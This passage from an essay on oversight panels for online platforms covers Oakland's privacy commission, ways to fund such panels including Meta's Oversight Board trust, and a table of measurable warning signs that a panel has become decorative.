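Even so, the commission had more influence than Twitter's council had in its last years. Its vote gave opponents a public recommendation to cite, and elected politicians had to overrule it on the record. The commission also kept a role after the contract was approved. In June 2026 it reviewed the previous year's report on the plate readers, according to the draft minutes in the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *July 2 Privacy Advisory Commissions Agenda* (2026). These regular reviews let members ask whether the cameras have caused the problems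 they feared.

The defeat may still harm the commission. Briefly's *Oakland rejects $2 million contract with surveillance company* reports that two commissioners resigned in the week before the committee's vote, and that one of them then sued the police department. The commission was already short of members. The Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Meeting Agenda* (2025) for 6 November lists two of the nine seats as vacant, and only five members voted at the June 2026 meeting.

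Unlike Oakland's residents, who can vote out council members who ignore the commission, users can't vote out a platform's managers. A private panel's agreement therefore needs to create some of the pressure that elections would. It could require an executive who rejects a major recommendation to explain the decision at a public meeting where the panel can ask questions.

### Who pays

An operator that pays for a panel can weaken it without changing its formal powers. Common or plausible sources of funding are the operator's annual budget, an endowed trust, an industry levy and public funds.

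Funding from the operator's annual budget is the easiest kind to arrange and to withdraw. Members may criticise the operator a month before it decides on the next year's funding, and this can affect what they write even if nobody makes a threat.

A trust like the Oversight Board's holds money that the operator can't take back, but it protects a panel only until the money runs out. Suppose a small panel costs £300,000 a year, mostly for a clerk, a statistician and other staff. A trust that spends 4% of its capital each year would need £7.5 million to support the panel indefinitely. A trust that spends down its capital could pay for five years with £1.5 million. The smaller trust is much easier to obtain, but the panel would have to ask the company for more money in the fourth year.

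The Oversight Board reached that position in 2026. In April, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had told members it might stop funding the board after 2028. According to its unnamed sources, Meta had already cut funding significantly that year and signalled further cuts for 2027 and 2028. Staff expected more layoffs. One option was for the trust to create a new body to do similar work for other platforms.

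On 28 May the Board announced more funding from Meta. A Reuters report published by CNA, *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028*, compares the amount with Meta's 2024 commitment of at least $30 million a year for three years. The new sum is less than half of one year's funding at the earlier rate. Meta is adding it to a trust that may hold other money, so it doesn't show how much the Board will be able to spend in 2028. It also leaves open what happens after 2028, which was the main question in April.

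An operator can reduce a panel's referrals as well as its funding. Platformer's sources also said that Meta had been referring fewer cases and policy questions to the Board. The Board's co-chair, Carozza, wrote in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that Meta had renewed its commitment to refer difficult cases and respond publicly to recommendations, but his statement doesn't give a minimum number of referrals. A panel that chooses its own cases is less vulnerable to a drop in referrals.

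A levy is a compulsory charge on every company of a certain kind. The European Union charges the largest platforms a yearly fee to fund the Commission's supervision of them. No single company can cut off a body funded this way, and a platform gains nothing financially by refusing to cooperate. However, a levy needs legislation, and it suits a panel that covers several platforms better than one set up by a single company.

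Public funding removes the platform's control over a panel's budget but can give the government that control. Amsterdam paid for its Participation Council through an annual subsidy, so the council depended on the city it was criticising. The risk is greater for a panel that reviews political speech, since ministers may care a great deal about which posts stay up. A multi-year grant from a foundation, or from a public body that ministers don't direct, would reduce the risk.

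A new panel on a single platform will probably have to take the operator's money. A rolling trust is a reasonable compromise. Each year the operator pays for the panel's work three years ahead, so its 2027 payment covers 2030. If the operator stops paying from 2028, the panel still has funds until the end of 2030, long enough to finish its audits, publish them and look for another sponsor.

### Signs that a panel has become decorative

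A panel can lose an argument without being decorative. Oakland's commission lost its most prominent case in public, after a real debate. A decorative panel has no effect on what the company does, even if it meets regularly, appears in the annual report and has a much friendlier relationship with its operator. The tests below use figures that a clerk can collect. The warning levels are suggestions, and the panel should set its own before the first year's results come in.

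| Sign | What to measure each year | Warning level |
|---|---|---|
| The operator chooses the cases | Share of cases that the panel drew at random or picked itself | Below 80% |
| Consultation comes too late | Days between the panel's first briefing on a major change and its launch | Fewer than 60 |
| Evidence is missing | Share of requested files that arrived complete and on time | Below 90% |
| Replies are late | Share of recommendations with a reasoned reply by the deadline | Below 90% |
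| Findings stay unpublished | Share of findings public within 30 days of the panel's vote | Below 95%, or any finding the operator blocked |
| Nobody tracks changes | Share of accepted recommendations with a measurement before and after the change | Below 50% |
| Seats stay empty | Share of seats vacant, averaged over the year | Above 10% |

Operators can make some of these figures look better than their performance. If an operator answers six of ten recommendations in 40 days and ignores the other four, it can truthfully report an average response time of 40 days. The panel should instead report the share of recommendations answered on time and count silence as late, which gives 60% in this example. A reply that merely thanks the panel should also count as late.

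A high acceptance rate can mislead too. An operator may accept 19 of 20 recommendations because it had already planned to do 15 of them, or because members have learned to ask only for what they will get. The operator can make this possible to check by giving the clerk a sealed list of its planned changes at the start of each year. At the end of the year, the clerk opens the list and counts the accepted recommendations that weren't on it. If the count is zero two years running, the panel should say so in its annual report and ask for stronger powers, or its members should consider resigning.
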